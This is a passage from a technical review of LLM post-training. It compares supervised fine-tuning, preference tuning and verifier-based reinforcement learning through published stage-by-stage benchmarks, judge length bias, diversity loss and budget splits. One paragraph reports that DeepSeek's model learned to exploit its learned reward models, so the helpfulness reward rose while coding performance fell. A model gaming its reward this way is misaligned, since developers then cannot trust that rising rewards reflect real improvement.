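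Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on the state of the base model. In synthetic tasks with three small models, some models could reliably perform every step of a problem but never combined the steps. RLVR did not help them because they never produced a correct solution to reinforce. This follows from the GRPO formula, which gives no learning signal when all 16 sampled answers are wrong. A modest amount of supervised training on combined steps produced the first correct solutions, and reinforcement learning then gave large gains. RLVR therefore sometimes needs instruction data before it can work.

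RLVR can also add little after SFT on good demonstrations. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) trained a 3B Qwen assistant to diagnose faults in simulated training runs. On the harder test tasks, SFT on 1,200 correct answers raised the score from 30.9 to 82.8. RLVR after that added 0.2 points, which could be noise, and RLVR without the demonstrations added 1.6. Many of the mistakes left after SFT were the same in every sample, so RLVR had few differences between samples to learn from. But the reinforcement learning lasted only 60 steps, and the demonstrations were perfect because the program that made the tasks also supplied the answers. The experiment is a good reason not to credit a whole pipeline's gain to its last stage, but it is weak evidence about runs as long as DeepSeek's.

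### On-policy distillation and the order of stages

A newer method combines features of SFT and RLVR. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own answer, and a stronger teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token at every position. With $\pi$ for the student and $q$ for the teacher, the loss is

$$L_{\text{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

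The student trains on text it generates, as in RLVR, but gets feedback on each token instead of a single score for the whole answer. The method needs prompts and a teacher, but no stored answers or preference pairs. *H²SD* (2026) notes that the teacher's tokenizer often has to be compatible with the student's, which limits the choice of teacher.

Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, studied how the three methods affect one another. They used the 4B Qwen3 base model as the student and the 14B Qwen3 assistant as the teacher, changed one stage at a time, and averaged scores over six mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark.

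With on-policy distillation alone, the student reached 29.2% after 200 steps. A short round of SFT beforehand raised this to 35.3%. A student first trained with RLVR began distillation at 38.5%, much higher than the other students, but fell to 28.4% as it moved closer to the teacher. Applying RLVR to the teacher instead brought the student to 42.2%, and adding the short SFT round raised that to 43.8%, though this recipe required extra training.

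The order also mattered when RLVR came last. After 260 steps of RLVR, students prepared with on-policy distillation scored between 38.5% and 43.1%, while those prepared with SFT scored between 33.4% and 36.8%, although the two groups had started at similar scores. Acikgoz and colleagues mainly tested one pair of fairly small models, on tasks with checkable answers and without a preference stage. Even so, their results make it hard to assign a fixed value to any kind of data, because the same stage can help or harm depending on what came before it.

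### Where there is no checker

RLVR needs a program, or at least a reference answer, to check whether a response is right. Nobody has one for whether an essay is good, a reply has the right tone, or a piece of advice is harmful. Training on checkable problems may not make up for this. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that reasoning learned through RLVR helps much less with general question answering than with checkable problems.

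Programs can enforce a few matters of taste. To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek rewarded the share of words in the right language, accepting slightly lower performance to make the answers readable. For most other qualities, it used the older methods. It reused some of V3's instruction data for writing and translation. It also trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 preference pairs that V3 had judged, and a safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

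DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because the model learned to exploit them. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek had avoided learned reward models for mathematics and code for the same reason. For writing and conversation, where it had no better signal than the preference-based rewards, whether to collect more good answers or more judgements of answers remains an open question.

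## What each training stage adds when it is measured

Ai2 has published a checkpoint after each post-training stage for three generations of its assistants, so anyone can test a model before and after its preference tuning. The stage that adds most depends on what is measured. Preference tuning adds most to judged chat quality, SFT adds most to the safety of chat models, and RLVR now adds most to precise instruction following. For mathematics, the stage that adds most has changed as the data changed. A stage's measured share of the improvement also depends on which tests are counted and what the model had already learned when the stage began.

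### The early pattern in Tülu 2

In *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), Ivison, Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Llama 2 on 326,154 instruction examples, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. They also tested the base models, which Ai2's later stage-by-stage tables leave out. The table shows how the smallest and largest models scored on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), GSM8K, the HumanEval programming test, TydiQA (questions in many languages) and AlpacaEval. The last column is the share of toxic answers to prompts written to provoke them.

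| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | TydiQA | AlpacaEval | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 41.8 | 12.0 | 26.8 | 51.2 | Not tested | 77.3 |
| 7B after SFT | 50.4 | 34.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 | 73.9 | 7.0 |
| 7B after DPO | 50.7 | 34.5 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 85.1 | 0.5 |
| 70B base | 64.5 | 55.5 | 60.1 | 62.6 | Not tested | 84.2 |
| 70B after SFT | 67.3 | 73.0 | 68.5 | 53.6 | 86.6 | 0.5 |
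| 70B after DPO | 67.8 | 71.5 | 68.9 | 35.8 | 95.1 | 0.2 |

SFT produced almost all of the gain in school mathematics and most of the drop in toxic answers. The toxicity comparison is rough because the base models' prompts had no chat template. DPO changed most accuracy scores by three points or less, but it raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.5 to 11.2 points and made the 70B model's answers 40% longer.

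Scores on TydiQA, the multilingual test, fell at both stages. Ivison and colleagues used mostly English instruction and preference data, and they suggest adding other languages to both. At 70B, DPO made the model much better at chat, as measured by AlpacaEval, but lowered its TydiQA score enough to bring the average over all tests down from 73.8 to 72.1. Whether DPO improved the 70B model therefore depends on how much weight one gives to languages other than English.

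### Tülu 3

A year later Ai2 built a much larger preference dataset and added RLVR as a third stage. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports scores after each stage at three model sizes. Each cell below gives the scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. Some test settings differed for the 405B model, so its scores are best compared with one another.

| Test | What it covers | 8B | 70B | 405B |
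|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 76.2 / 84.3 / 87.6 | 91.1 / 93.5 / 93.5 | 93.6 / 94.2 / 95.5 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 31.5 / 42.0 / 43.7 | 53.7 / 62.3 / 63.0 | 63.4 / 59.9 / 67.3 |
| HumanEval+ | Programming | 81.4 / 78.6 / 79.2 | 87.3 / 88.4 / 88.0 | 93.3 / 93.9 / 92.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning puzzles | 69.7 / 68.7 / 69.0 | 82.6 / 84.8 / 85.0 | 88.0 / 88.8 / 88.6 |
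| DROP | Reading comprehension | 61.3 / 62.5 / 62.6 | 77.2 / 74.1 / 74.3 | Not listed |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 65.9 / 68.7 / 68.2 | 78.9 / 83.3 / 83.1 | 84.4 / 86.6 / 87.0 |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 29.3 / 29.3 / 29.1 | 48.6 / 46.3 / 46.5 | 55.7 / 55.4 / 55.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 46.8 / 56.1 / 55.0 | 55.7 / 67.9 / 67.6 | Not listed |
| IFEval | Precise instructions | 72.8 / 81.1 / 82.4 | 82.1 / 82.6 / 83.2 | 82.4 / 85.0 / 86.0 |
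| AlpacaEval 2 | Judged chat | 12.4 / 33.5 / 34.5 | 26.3 / 49.6 / 49.8 | 30.4 / 49.8 / 51.4 |
| Safety | Average of six tests | 93.1 / 87.2 / 85.5 | 94.4 / 89.0 / 88.3 | 87.7 / 85.5 / 86.7 |

DPO raised the overall average by 4.1 points at 8B, 3.6 at 70B and 2.1 at 405B. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for 43% of the rise at 8B, 54% at 70B and 89% at 405B. Preference tuning therefore has a large benefit at every size if one trusts AlpacaEval 2. Without that test, the gain is still useful at 8B but almost nothing at 405B, where the average over the other nine tests rose by only about a quarter of a point.

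RLVR raised the averages only slightly, but Ai2 used it on a narrow set of prompts. These came from GSM8K, MATH and IFEval-style instructions, and those are the tests where the 8B model improved. The clearest result is on MATH at 405B, where DPO lowered the score by 3.5 points and RLVR then raised it by 7.4.

### Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* applies the three stages to Ai2's own base models. Each cell in this table again gives the scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR. IFBench tests models on kinds of precise instructions that IFEval doesn't cover.

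| Test | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B | Think 7B | Think 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 / 79.6 / 87.3 | 74.4 / 86.6 / 93.4 | 94.4 / 92.4 / 95.1 | 95.6 / 95.9 / 96.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 / 20.4 / 32.5 | 8.2 / 23.3 / 57.9 | 57.6 / 62.7 / 64.6 | 66.2 / 70.7 / 72.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.0 / 18.8 / 29.5 | 35.4 / 49.6 / 54.7 | 67.8 / 75.1 / 75.2 | 75.8 / 81.9 / 83.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 51.0 / 69.3 / 71.2 | 69.0 / 82.1 / 84.0 | 84.1 / 83.7 / 86.6 | 88.8 / 89.1 / 89.8 |
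| GPQA | 30.0 / 37.9 / 40.4 | 41.3 / 47.9 / 48.6 | 45.8 / 48.6 / 46.2 | 55.7 / 57.6 / 58.1 |
| MMLU | 67.1 / 69.1 / 69.1 | 79.0 / 81.9 / 80.9 | 74.9 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 85.3 / 85.2 / 85.4 |
| IFEval | 81.7 / 82.0 / 85.6 | 87.7 / 87.3 / 88.8 | 77.9 / 75.9 / 88.2 | 83.9 / 80.6 / 89.0 |
| IFBench | 27.4 / 29.3 / 32.3 | 29.7 / 36.3 / 39.7 | 30.0 / 28.3 / 41.6 | 37.0 / 34.4 / 47.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 / 43.3 / 40.9 | 42.2 / 69.7 / 59.8 | 43.9 / 50.6 / 52.1 | 69.1 / 78.6 / 74.2 |
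| Safety | 89.5 / 89.9 / 87.6 | 92.1 / 88.9 / 89.5 | 65.8 / 67.7 / 70.7 | 64.8 / 65.3 / 68.8 |

Small differences in this table may be noise. When Ai2 ran its tests three times on each of 14 models, the scores had an average standard deviation of about 1.5 points on GPQA, 1.2 on AlpacaEval and 0.9 on IFEval, but only about 0.2 on MMLU.

Ai2's releases from late 2026 don't supersede this comparison because they don't include a new general assistant. *Introducing Olmicro* describes five small base models, and *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes a 4B agent for web research.

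### Tasks with right answers

DPO improved accuracy far more in Olmo 3 Instruct than it had in Tülu 2. It raised AIME 2025 scores by 13 points at 7B and 15 at 32B, and BIG-Bench Hard scores by 18 points at 7B and 13 at 32B. This suggests that preference tuning can improve more than style. The difference from Tülu 2 may come mostly from the data, since Ai2 paired answers from a strong reasoning model with answers from a very weak one.

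But some of this gain may be recovered ability. The 7B Think checkpoint from which Olmo 3 Instruct started scored 57.6 on AIME 2025 with long reasoning. Training on the Instruct data, which had no reasoning traces, lowered the score to 7.2, and DPO and RLVR then raised it to 32.5. A table that starts from the Instruct SFT checkpoint shows a gain of 25 points but omits the earlier, higher score. Ai2 still had good reason to start from the Think checkpoint, because doing so raised a development version's average after SFT from 44.5 to 47.8.

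SFT clearly produced most of the gains in the Think models. The later stages, DPO and RLVR, together added 7.0 points to the 7B model's AIME 2025 score. The table doesn't include the base model, but SFT added more than that unless the base already scored above 50. DPO contributed most of the gain after SFT in programming, while RLVR's contribution to mathematics grew with more training. Ai2 extended the 32B RLVR run from 750 steps to 2,300, which raised the AIME 2025 score from 72.5 to 78.1, and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

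Geng and colleagues found that SFT and DPO can move scores in opposite directions on the same data, and this also happened with Olmo 3. Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered a 7B Think checkpoint's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the full pairs raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. DPO also raised the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 32 tries, so the gain is less likely to come only from greater consistency on problems the model could already solve.

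### Instructions, chat and safety

The case for using preference tuning to teach precise instruction following has weakened. DPO raised the IFEval score of Tülu 3 8B by 8.3 points, but that model had the lowest score of the three sizes after SFT. Where SFT had already brought a model above 80, DPO added at most 2.6 points, and it lowered the scores of both Think models. RLVR then raised those scores by 12.3 points at 7B and 8.4 at 32B, probably because it can directly reward anything a program can check, such as whether an answer has exactly three paragraphs. The two answers in a preference pair may differ in many other ways. The longer run for Olmo 3.1 Think raised its IFBench score from 47.6 to 68.1. However, Ai2's training prompts included constraints from IFEval and from IFBench's training set, so these gains may be smaller on other kinds of instructions.

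Chat benchmarks scored by a model judge show the opposite pattern. DPO raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 19 to 28 points in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 Instruct, and by 7 to 10 in Olmo 3 Think. RLVR mostly left the scores unchanged or lowered them. In Olmo 3.1 Think, the longer RLVR run lowered the score to 69.1, the same as after SFT. It is unclear from this score whether the extra training made the model worse at chat or removed features that the judge likes and users may not miss.

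Safety was highest after SFT in all three Tülu 3 models and in the larger Olmo 3 Instruct. It later declined in Tülu 3 even though about 15% of the prompts in the preference pool concerned safety or requests that a model should decline. The reasoning models started much lower and improved at each stage, and the longer run raised the 32B model's score from 68.8 to 83.6. Preference tuning seldom improved on SFT in these pipelines, though it may well be the right tool for safety when the pairs target it.

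### Why a judged win rate overstates the gain

The strongest evidence for preference tuning comes from AlpacaEval, which is also the weakest measure, because language models that act as judges tend to prefer the longer of two answers. Suppose two models write equally good answers, and the judge picks the longer one 60% of the time. If DPO makes one model's answer the longer of the two on 80% of prompts, that model wins 56% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4), six points above an even split, even though its answers are no better.

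Preference data teaches models to write longer answers. *Olmo 3* reports that in a fifth of its unfiltered GPT-judged pairs, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. In a fifth of the pairs made with a large and a small model, the difference was at least 564 tokens. DPO trains the model toward length as well as quality, and a judge that also prefers long answers then gives the model higher scores.

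After DPO, the 7B Tülu 2 model beat the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on AlpacaEval, 85.1 to 83.6, with answers that were 71% longer. On MT-Bench, which also uses GPT-4 as the judge, it scored 6.27 against GPT-3.5's 7.94. DPO had raised the model's AlpacaEval score by 11.2 points, while its MT-Bench score stayed flat.

For Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, Ai2 used a version of AlpacaEval that estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were the same length. The gains of around 20 points remain after that correction, so length alone doesn't explain them. But the correction doesn't adjust for other features of style, such as headings, lists and a confident tone. Raghavendra and colleagues' LIMA comparison showed how strongly these can influence a judge.

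Writing longer answers can inflate a model's chat score, but it can also improve its AIME score for a legitimate reason, since a model that writes out more steps often gets more mathematics right. Ai2 had to trade concise answers against mathematics scores when it built Olmo 3 Instruct. It kept only those chat and multi-turn pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens, which made the model more concise and lowered its mathematics scores. In Ai2's informal tests, staff almost always preferred the shorter answers. None of the stage tables above includes human ratings.

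The measured gain from DPO also depends on the amount of preference data. In one Olmo 3 experiment, AlpacaEval scores stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME 2024 scores were still rising when AlpacaEval scores began to fall. Ai2 therefore tuned the size of the dataset.

### Variety and values

Benchmark averages leave out effects that some users care about, such as the variety of a model's answers. In their April 2026 study of Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues found the early loss of diversity in Think and also followed the 7B models through every later stage. They used 13 checkpoints and 15 tasks, including summaries, code, stories and contested opinions. The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

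| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| RLVR | +4 | −5 |
| Left at the end | 38 | 34 |

Much of the collapse in diversity occurred during DPO in Instruct, but little of it did in Think, probably because SFT had left little diversity to remove. Conclusions about DPO's effect therefore depend on which model is studied. The two models ended with about the same diversity. Ai2's RL-Zero models, which go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average.

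A base model's answers vary partly because they are wrong in different ways, so losing some of that variety does no harm. To exclude this effect, Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers. On IFEval, 83% of the drop in diversity remained, so most of it was real narrowing, but on a set of simple programming problems only 38% remained. A GPT judge preferred the stories from Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but they were 63% less varied. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the variety, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time. All the models ran at the same sampling temperature, lower than the one recommended for the base model, so the exact percentages would change with other settings.

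The training stages also affect the opinions a model expresses. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different answers. They built 11 training sets in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10 points. They then trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. GRPO rewarded agreement with the opinions in the training set.

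The study's agreement score is the share of questions on which the model gives the first group's answer, counting only questions on which it gives either group's answer. If the first group supplies 70% of the training answers and the score is 0.9, the model has amplified the imbalance by 0.2. All five training paths amplified the imbalance on reworded versions of training questions. SFT alone and the paths ending in DPO amplified it most, and SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO amplified it least. Letting the model reason before answering reduced the amplification.

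The order of the final two stages, DPO and GRPO, changed the results even when the training sets were the same. Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. DPO makes the model so confident that nearly all the answers it samples for GRPO are the same, which leaves GRPO with little to learn from. DPO doesn't have this problem when it comes last, because it trains on fixed pairs and doesn't need varied samples.

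Earlier training also affected how easily later training could change a preference. Liu and colleagues used SFT to give Llama 3.1 8B a range of political leanings, then trained each version further. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced set brought every version back to an even split. DPO on a balanced set left the models close to where they had started, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing answers to regain balance. Some training sequences that included GRPO could not restore the balance with any data mixture. The experiments used multiple-choice opinion questions in a controlled setting, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to ordinary chat. Even so, the effect of DPO on a given dataset cannot be measured once and assumed to hold for models with different earlier training.

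### Why a stage's share depends on order

Even with perfect tests, the share of the gain that comes from preference data has no single value. Four invented scores for one base model illustrate this.

| | No preference tuning | Preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No SFT | 40 | 45 |
| SFT | 60 | 70 |

The full pipeline raises the score by 30 points, from 40 to 70. If we count SFT first, it adds 20 points (from 40 to 60) and preference tuning adds the remaining 10. If we count preference tuning first, it adds 5 points (from 40 to 45) and SFT adds the remaining 25. SFT's share of the gain is therefore either 67% or 83%, and both figures are correct because the share depends on the order of counting.

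The difference arises because the stages help each other. If their effects simply added up, the model with both would score 65. The other five points need both stages, and whichever comes second in the accounts gets them. One way to divide them is to average over both orders:

$$\text{SFT's credit} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(60-40) + (70-45)\big] = 22.5$$

$$\text{Preference tuning's credit} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(45-40) + (70-60)\big] = 7.5$$

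Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It splits the credit fairly but is a poor guide to spending, because a developer who already has the SFT model can gain 10 points from preference tuning, not 7.5.

Stage tables such as Ai2's, or the one for Rufus-Air, always show each stage's gain over the stages the developer ran before it. The figure for preference tuning therefore includes only what it adds after SFT, and the figure for RLVR only what it adds after both. If two stages teach the same thing, the gain counts toward the earlier one, while a gain that one stage makes possible by preparing the model for the next counts toward the later one.

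*Olmo 3* includes a partial test of what each stage adds. Ai2 compared the 7B Think model after SFT with versions trained further with DPO, RLVR or both, averaging each model's scores over ten benchmarks.

| | No RLVR | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

DPO adds 2.6 points without RLVR and 2.2 with it, for an average of 2.4. RLVR adds 1.8 points without DPO and 1.4 with it, for an average of 1.6. The two stages' effects overlap slightly but are mostly separate, at least in this model. Each score comes from a single run, and individual benchmarks vary more than the averages. RLVR raised the LiveCodeBench score by 2.9 points when applied directly after SFT but lowered it by 1.7 after DPO. This test can't measure SFT's contribution because every version included it.

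A stage can be worth running even if it lowers a score. When Ai2 limited the length of its preference pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct, the 7B model did worse after DPO than a version trained without the limit, but better after RLVR. Ai2 suspects that a concise model could make better use of the 8,000 tokens RLVR allowed for each answer.

### The experiment that would settle it

To measure the stages properly, researchers would need to test every combination of them on one base model. With SFT, preference tuning and RLVR, that makes eight models, from the untouched base to the full pipeline. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the order of the stages also matters, although the invented example assumes it doesn't. Testing every order as well would take 16 models. All the stages should use the same prompts, so that gains from new topics aren't attributed to a particular stage. Each model also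 needs several runs, because many of the differences are only one to three points.

Preference tuning straight from a base model is the rarest of these combinations. It is awkward because the base model seldom writes answers worth comparing, though a prompt like URIAL's could get usable ones from it.

The tests should cover mathematics, instructions, safety and diversity separately, since averaging them would revive the argument about how much each should count. For chat, people should judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and researchers should also report results for pairs of answers that are similar in length. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within three points takes about 1,070 comparisons. Comparing the full pipeline with each of the other seven models would take about 7,500 and, at Lambert's prices for human preferences, cost between $37,000 and $150,000.

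## How to divide a fixed budget between instructions and preferences

Scores from each training stage don't show whether a developer should have bought less of one kind of data and more of the other. Academic groups have since compared different splits of the same budget, which Meta never did for Llama 2, though only with small models. They found that once a model has seen about a thousand instruction examples for a task, preference pairs are usually the better purchase. The exact split seems to matter less than the first results suggested, and which kind of data is the better value in dollars depends a lot on who annotates it.

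### An equal-budget experiment

For *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra and colleagues trained models separately on summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. They set budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples and gave SFT 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of each budget. For example, when SFT got 25% of a 10,000-example budget, a model trained on 2,500 instruction examples and then, using DPO, on 7,500 preference pairs.

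The study took over 1,000 training runs on Llama and Qwen base models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters. To make this many runs practical, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They tested mathematics with GSM8K and instruction following with IFEval. For the other two tasks, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with reference answers.

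Within each task, the instruction and preference data both came from people or both came from models, so an effect of the data's source couldn't be mistaken for an effect of its type. The researchers also used different prompts for the two stages, because reusing prompts had hurt results in early tests.

### What the best split looked like

With a budget below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone gave the best results. As the budget grew, the best split moved towards preference data, often to three preference pairs for every instruction example. Results were similar with KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs.

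In their experiments on summarization, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a 25% SFT share did about as well as 20,000 examples with a 75% share. The smaller budget contains 1,250 instruction examples and 3,750 preference pairs, while the larger one contains 15,000 and 5,000. The additional 13,750 instruction examples and 1,250 pairs brought no visible improvement. This is good evidence that instruction data for a single narrow task soon stops helping, but weaker evidence about how much a preference pair is worth.

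In mathematics, some of the preference pairs' advantage may simply come from their wider range of problems. GSM8K has only about 7,500 training problems, so a set of 15,000 examples would have to include several solutions to the same problem, while the preference pairs used new problems from Tülu 3's data. The same doubt applies to Meta's comparisons for Llama 2.

The value of preferences also varied by task. In mathematics, the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone, as one would expect if the model learns most of what it needs from worked solutions. For helpfulness, the instruction data already reflected human judgements, because the researchers had picked the highest-rated answer to each prompt in Nvidia's HelpSteer data. The preference pairs added the lowest-rated answer.

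These findings apply to fairly small sets of short answers. Guha and colleagues' reasoning models did best with 1.2 million examples, 60 times the largest budget here. Nobody has published a comparable test of how to divide a budget of that size.

### Why preference tuning fails from a cold start

Spending some of the budget on SFT helps even when preference pairs are the better use of most of it. Raghavendra and colleagues tested spending everything on pairs by running DPO directly on base models. The smallest models barely improved on any task. The 8B model got better at summarizing and following precise instructions once it had enough pairs, but only slightly better at mathematics. The researchers call this the cold-start problem. Giving SFT less than 10% of the budget largely solved it, raising GSM8K results by 15 to 20%. Instruction following improved more gradually as the SFT share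 rose.

To find out what had gone wrong, they read answers to 50 GSM8K test questions and checked whether each answer was correct, contained any steps, and followed the exact format the prompt asked for. In one question, a pair of boots costs five dollars more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The table lists four versions of Llama 3.1 8B with their average answer length over the 50 questions.

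| Training | Average length (characters) | Answer to the boots question |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 289 | $200, with no working |
| 1,000 instruction examples | 426 | Clear steps, but subtracts the five dollars and gets $94 |
| 10,000 preference pairs | 568 | A numbered list that wrongly puts the boots at $38, then keeps repeating one line |
| 1,000 instruction examples, then 9,000 pairs | 446 | Clear steps and the correct $104 |

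The base model often replied with a word or phrase even when the prompt asked for steps. DPO alone made it write more, but the extra text often rambled. SFT on 1,000 examples taught it to write out a solution, and DPO could then improve the steps.

Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to DPO's penalty for moving far from the reference model. In the exact solution to the DPO objective, a reward advantage of $r$ multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{r/\beta}$. If writing out the steps raises the reward by 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of a step-by-step answer rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. A base model that writes out steps in one of every 10,000 answers would then do so in only about 1.5% of them, while a model that a little SFT had already brought to 50% would do so in more than 99%.

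In this example, halving $\beta$ to 0.05 would square the factor to about 22,000, and even the base model would end up writing steps 69% of the time. When the researchers lowered $\beta$ in real runs from the base model, mathematics scores improved only slightly, so the penalty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The pairs are probably part of the problem. The researchers took both answers in each mathematics pair from a Llama model already trained on 1,000 worked solutions. Most pairs must therefore compare one step-by-step solution with another, so they contain little information about whether to write steps at all. The runs with no SFT also depended on those 1,000 solutions, although the budget doesn't count them.

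In his summary of the research, Raghavendra says that a little SFT teaches the style of multistep reasoning, so the weaker signal from preferences can improve accuracy. More SFT still helps, but in his view the gains are small for what the data costs.

Other groups have had the same problem. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) reports that DPO made the original LLaMA worse and recommends doing SFT first for weak base models. In *DiaTool-DPO* (2025), which studies models that call software tools, skipping SFT lowered all but one of an 8B model's scores.

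How much skipping SFT hurts depends on the preference method. *Insights into Alignment* (2024) found that without SFT, Mistral 7B did worse in dialogue after DPO than after SFT alone, while KTO and CPO roughly matched SFT. Raghavendra and colleagues, however, found that KTO also benefited from some SFT beforehand. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) reports chat scores for Llama 3.1 8B of 6.7 after SFT alone, 14.8 after ORPO on the base model, and 23.4 after SFT followed by DPO. ORPO reduces the cold-start problem, probably because its loss includes an SFT-like term, but a separate SFT stage followed by DPO still scored higher.

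A developer can also do too much SFT. The best model in *Zephyr* (2023) was trained with one pass through its instruction data and three through its preference data. After more than one pass of SFT, longer DPO training made the model worse.

### From examples to dollars

A budget measured in examples does not reflect the difference in price between an answer and a preference label. On Microsoft's Azure service in early 2025, Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for each mathematics answer written by GPT-4o and $0.0011 for each preference label. At those prices, $23 buys 10,000 answers or about 20,900 labels.

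Making instruction data 25% of the examples is different from spending 25% of the budget on it. With $23, a developer who wanted three preference labels for every answer would buy about 4,100 answers and 12,300 labels, and would spend 41% of the money on instruction data. A developer who spent only 25% of the money on instruction data would get 2,500 answers and about 15,700 labels, or more than six per answer.

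The researchers then recalculated the costs of their existing runs at other prices, ranging from an answer costing ten times as much as a label to a label costing five times as much as an answer. If an answer costs a cent and a label a tenth of a cent, $10 buys 1,000 answers or 10,000 labels, which strengthens the case for preferences. If an answer costs a tenth of a cent and a label half a cent, $10 buys 10,000 answers or 2,000 labels, and SFT looks better. They advise starting with some SFT and then spending most of the money on preferences, unless the budget is small or answers are much cheaper than labels.

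For human work, they cite prices of $0.50 to $1.00 for a written example and $0.67 for a preference label. They describe the ratio as between 2:1 and 1:1, but these prices give 1.5:1 to 0.75:1, so a label may cost more than a written answer, at least for short, simple tasks. For expert work, ratios such as 5:1 or 10:1 may be more realistic, because a careful proof or a working program takes far longer to write than a typical crowdworker's answer.

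The budgets leave out the cost of training, which is tiny compared with the cost of human annotation but not compared with GPT-4o's prices. Raghavendra and colleagues put the training cost at $0.00001 per example, but their figures (10,000 examples in an hour on a GPU that rents for $1.75) work out to about $0.00018, or a sixth of the price of a synthetic label.

### How exact the split needs to be

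A rule for dividing a budget is more useful if small errors in the split do little harm to performance. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, tested this by looking for all the splits that performed close to the best one. They used the same four tasks and five SFT shares, with models of up to 14 billion parameters and GRPO as well as DPO. On most tasks, splits covering 55% to 75% of the possible range scored within 10% of the best.

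A good split can be worth four times as much data yet improve the score only slightly, because scores rise slowly as data grows. In the power-law fits for Llama 3 8B, quadrupling the Dolly instruction data raised the IFEval score by about 7%. A split that wastes three quarters of the budget could therefore still score within 10% of the best.

However, ten percent is a wide margin. If the best split scores 80 on GSM8K, a split that scores 72 still falls within it, and that eight-point gap is larger than DPO's gain in Tülu 3's average score at any model size. Some of the apparent freedom in choosing a split also comes from tasks where training hardly helped. Qwen2.5 7B scored about 2.0 for helpfulness before training and 2.3 after, so almost any split counted as close to the best.

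The acceptable range of splits generally grew with model size, though partly because larger models score higher and 10% of a higher score is a wider margin. When Wang and colleagues used a fixed margin in points instead, only one split was acceptable for mathematics on Llama 3.1 8B. The range also widened as instruction examples became more expensive relative to pairs. It narrowed when the researchers set the budget in computing time. DPO takes two to three times as long per example as SFT, and on the smallest Llama model only one split came within 10% of the best mathematics score.

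Wang and colleagues suggest trying the five splits on the smallest model in a family and choosing the middle of the range that works. In their tests, the chosen split scored within 5% of the larger model's best score 94.3% of the time. They also compared this search with dividing the examples equally in three settings. The search succeeded in 90% to 95% of cases, and equal division succeeded in 20% to 60%. Five trial runs on a 1B model cost about $2, roughly the same as one run on an 8B model, so the search is well worth doing.

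The search is meant for budgets of 5,000 examples or more. Below that, the ranking of the splits often changed from one budget to the next, so the switch from SFT alone to a mixture at around 1,000 examples is best treated as a rough guide.

Both studies train and test on one kind of task at a time, which probably makes instruction data look redundant sooner than it would for a general assistant that needs many skills. But they also run DPO on fixed pairs that the model in training didn't write, which may undervalue preference data, since Meta gained from collecting fresh comparisons of each new model's answers. The GPT-4o verdicts in the first study may favour style over substance. Both studies also use LoRA, so the best split could be different for fully training a much larger model.

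### Human and synthetic pairs for the same money

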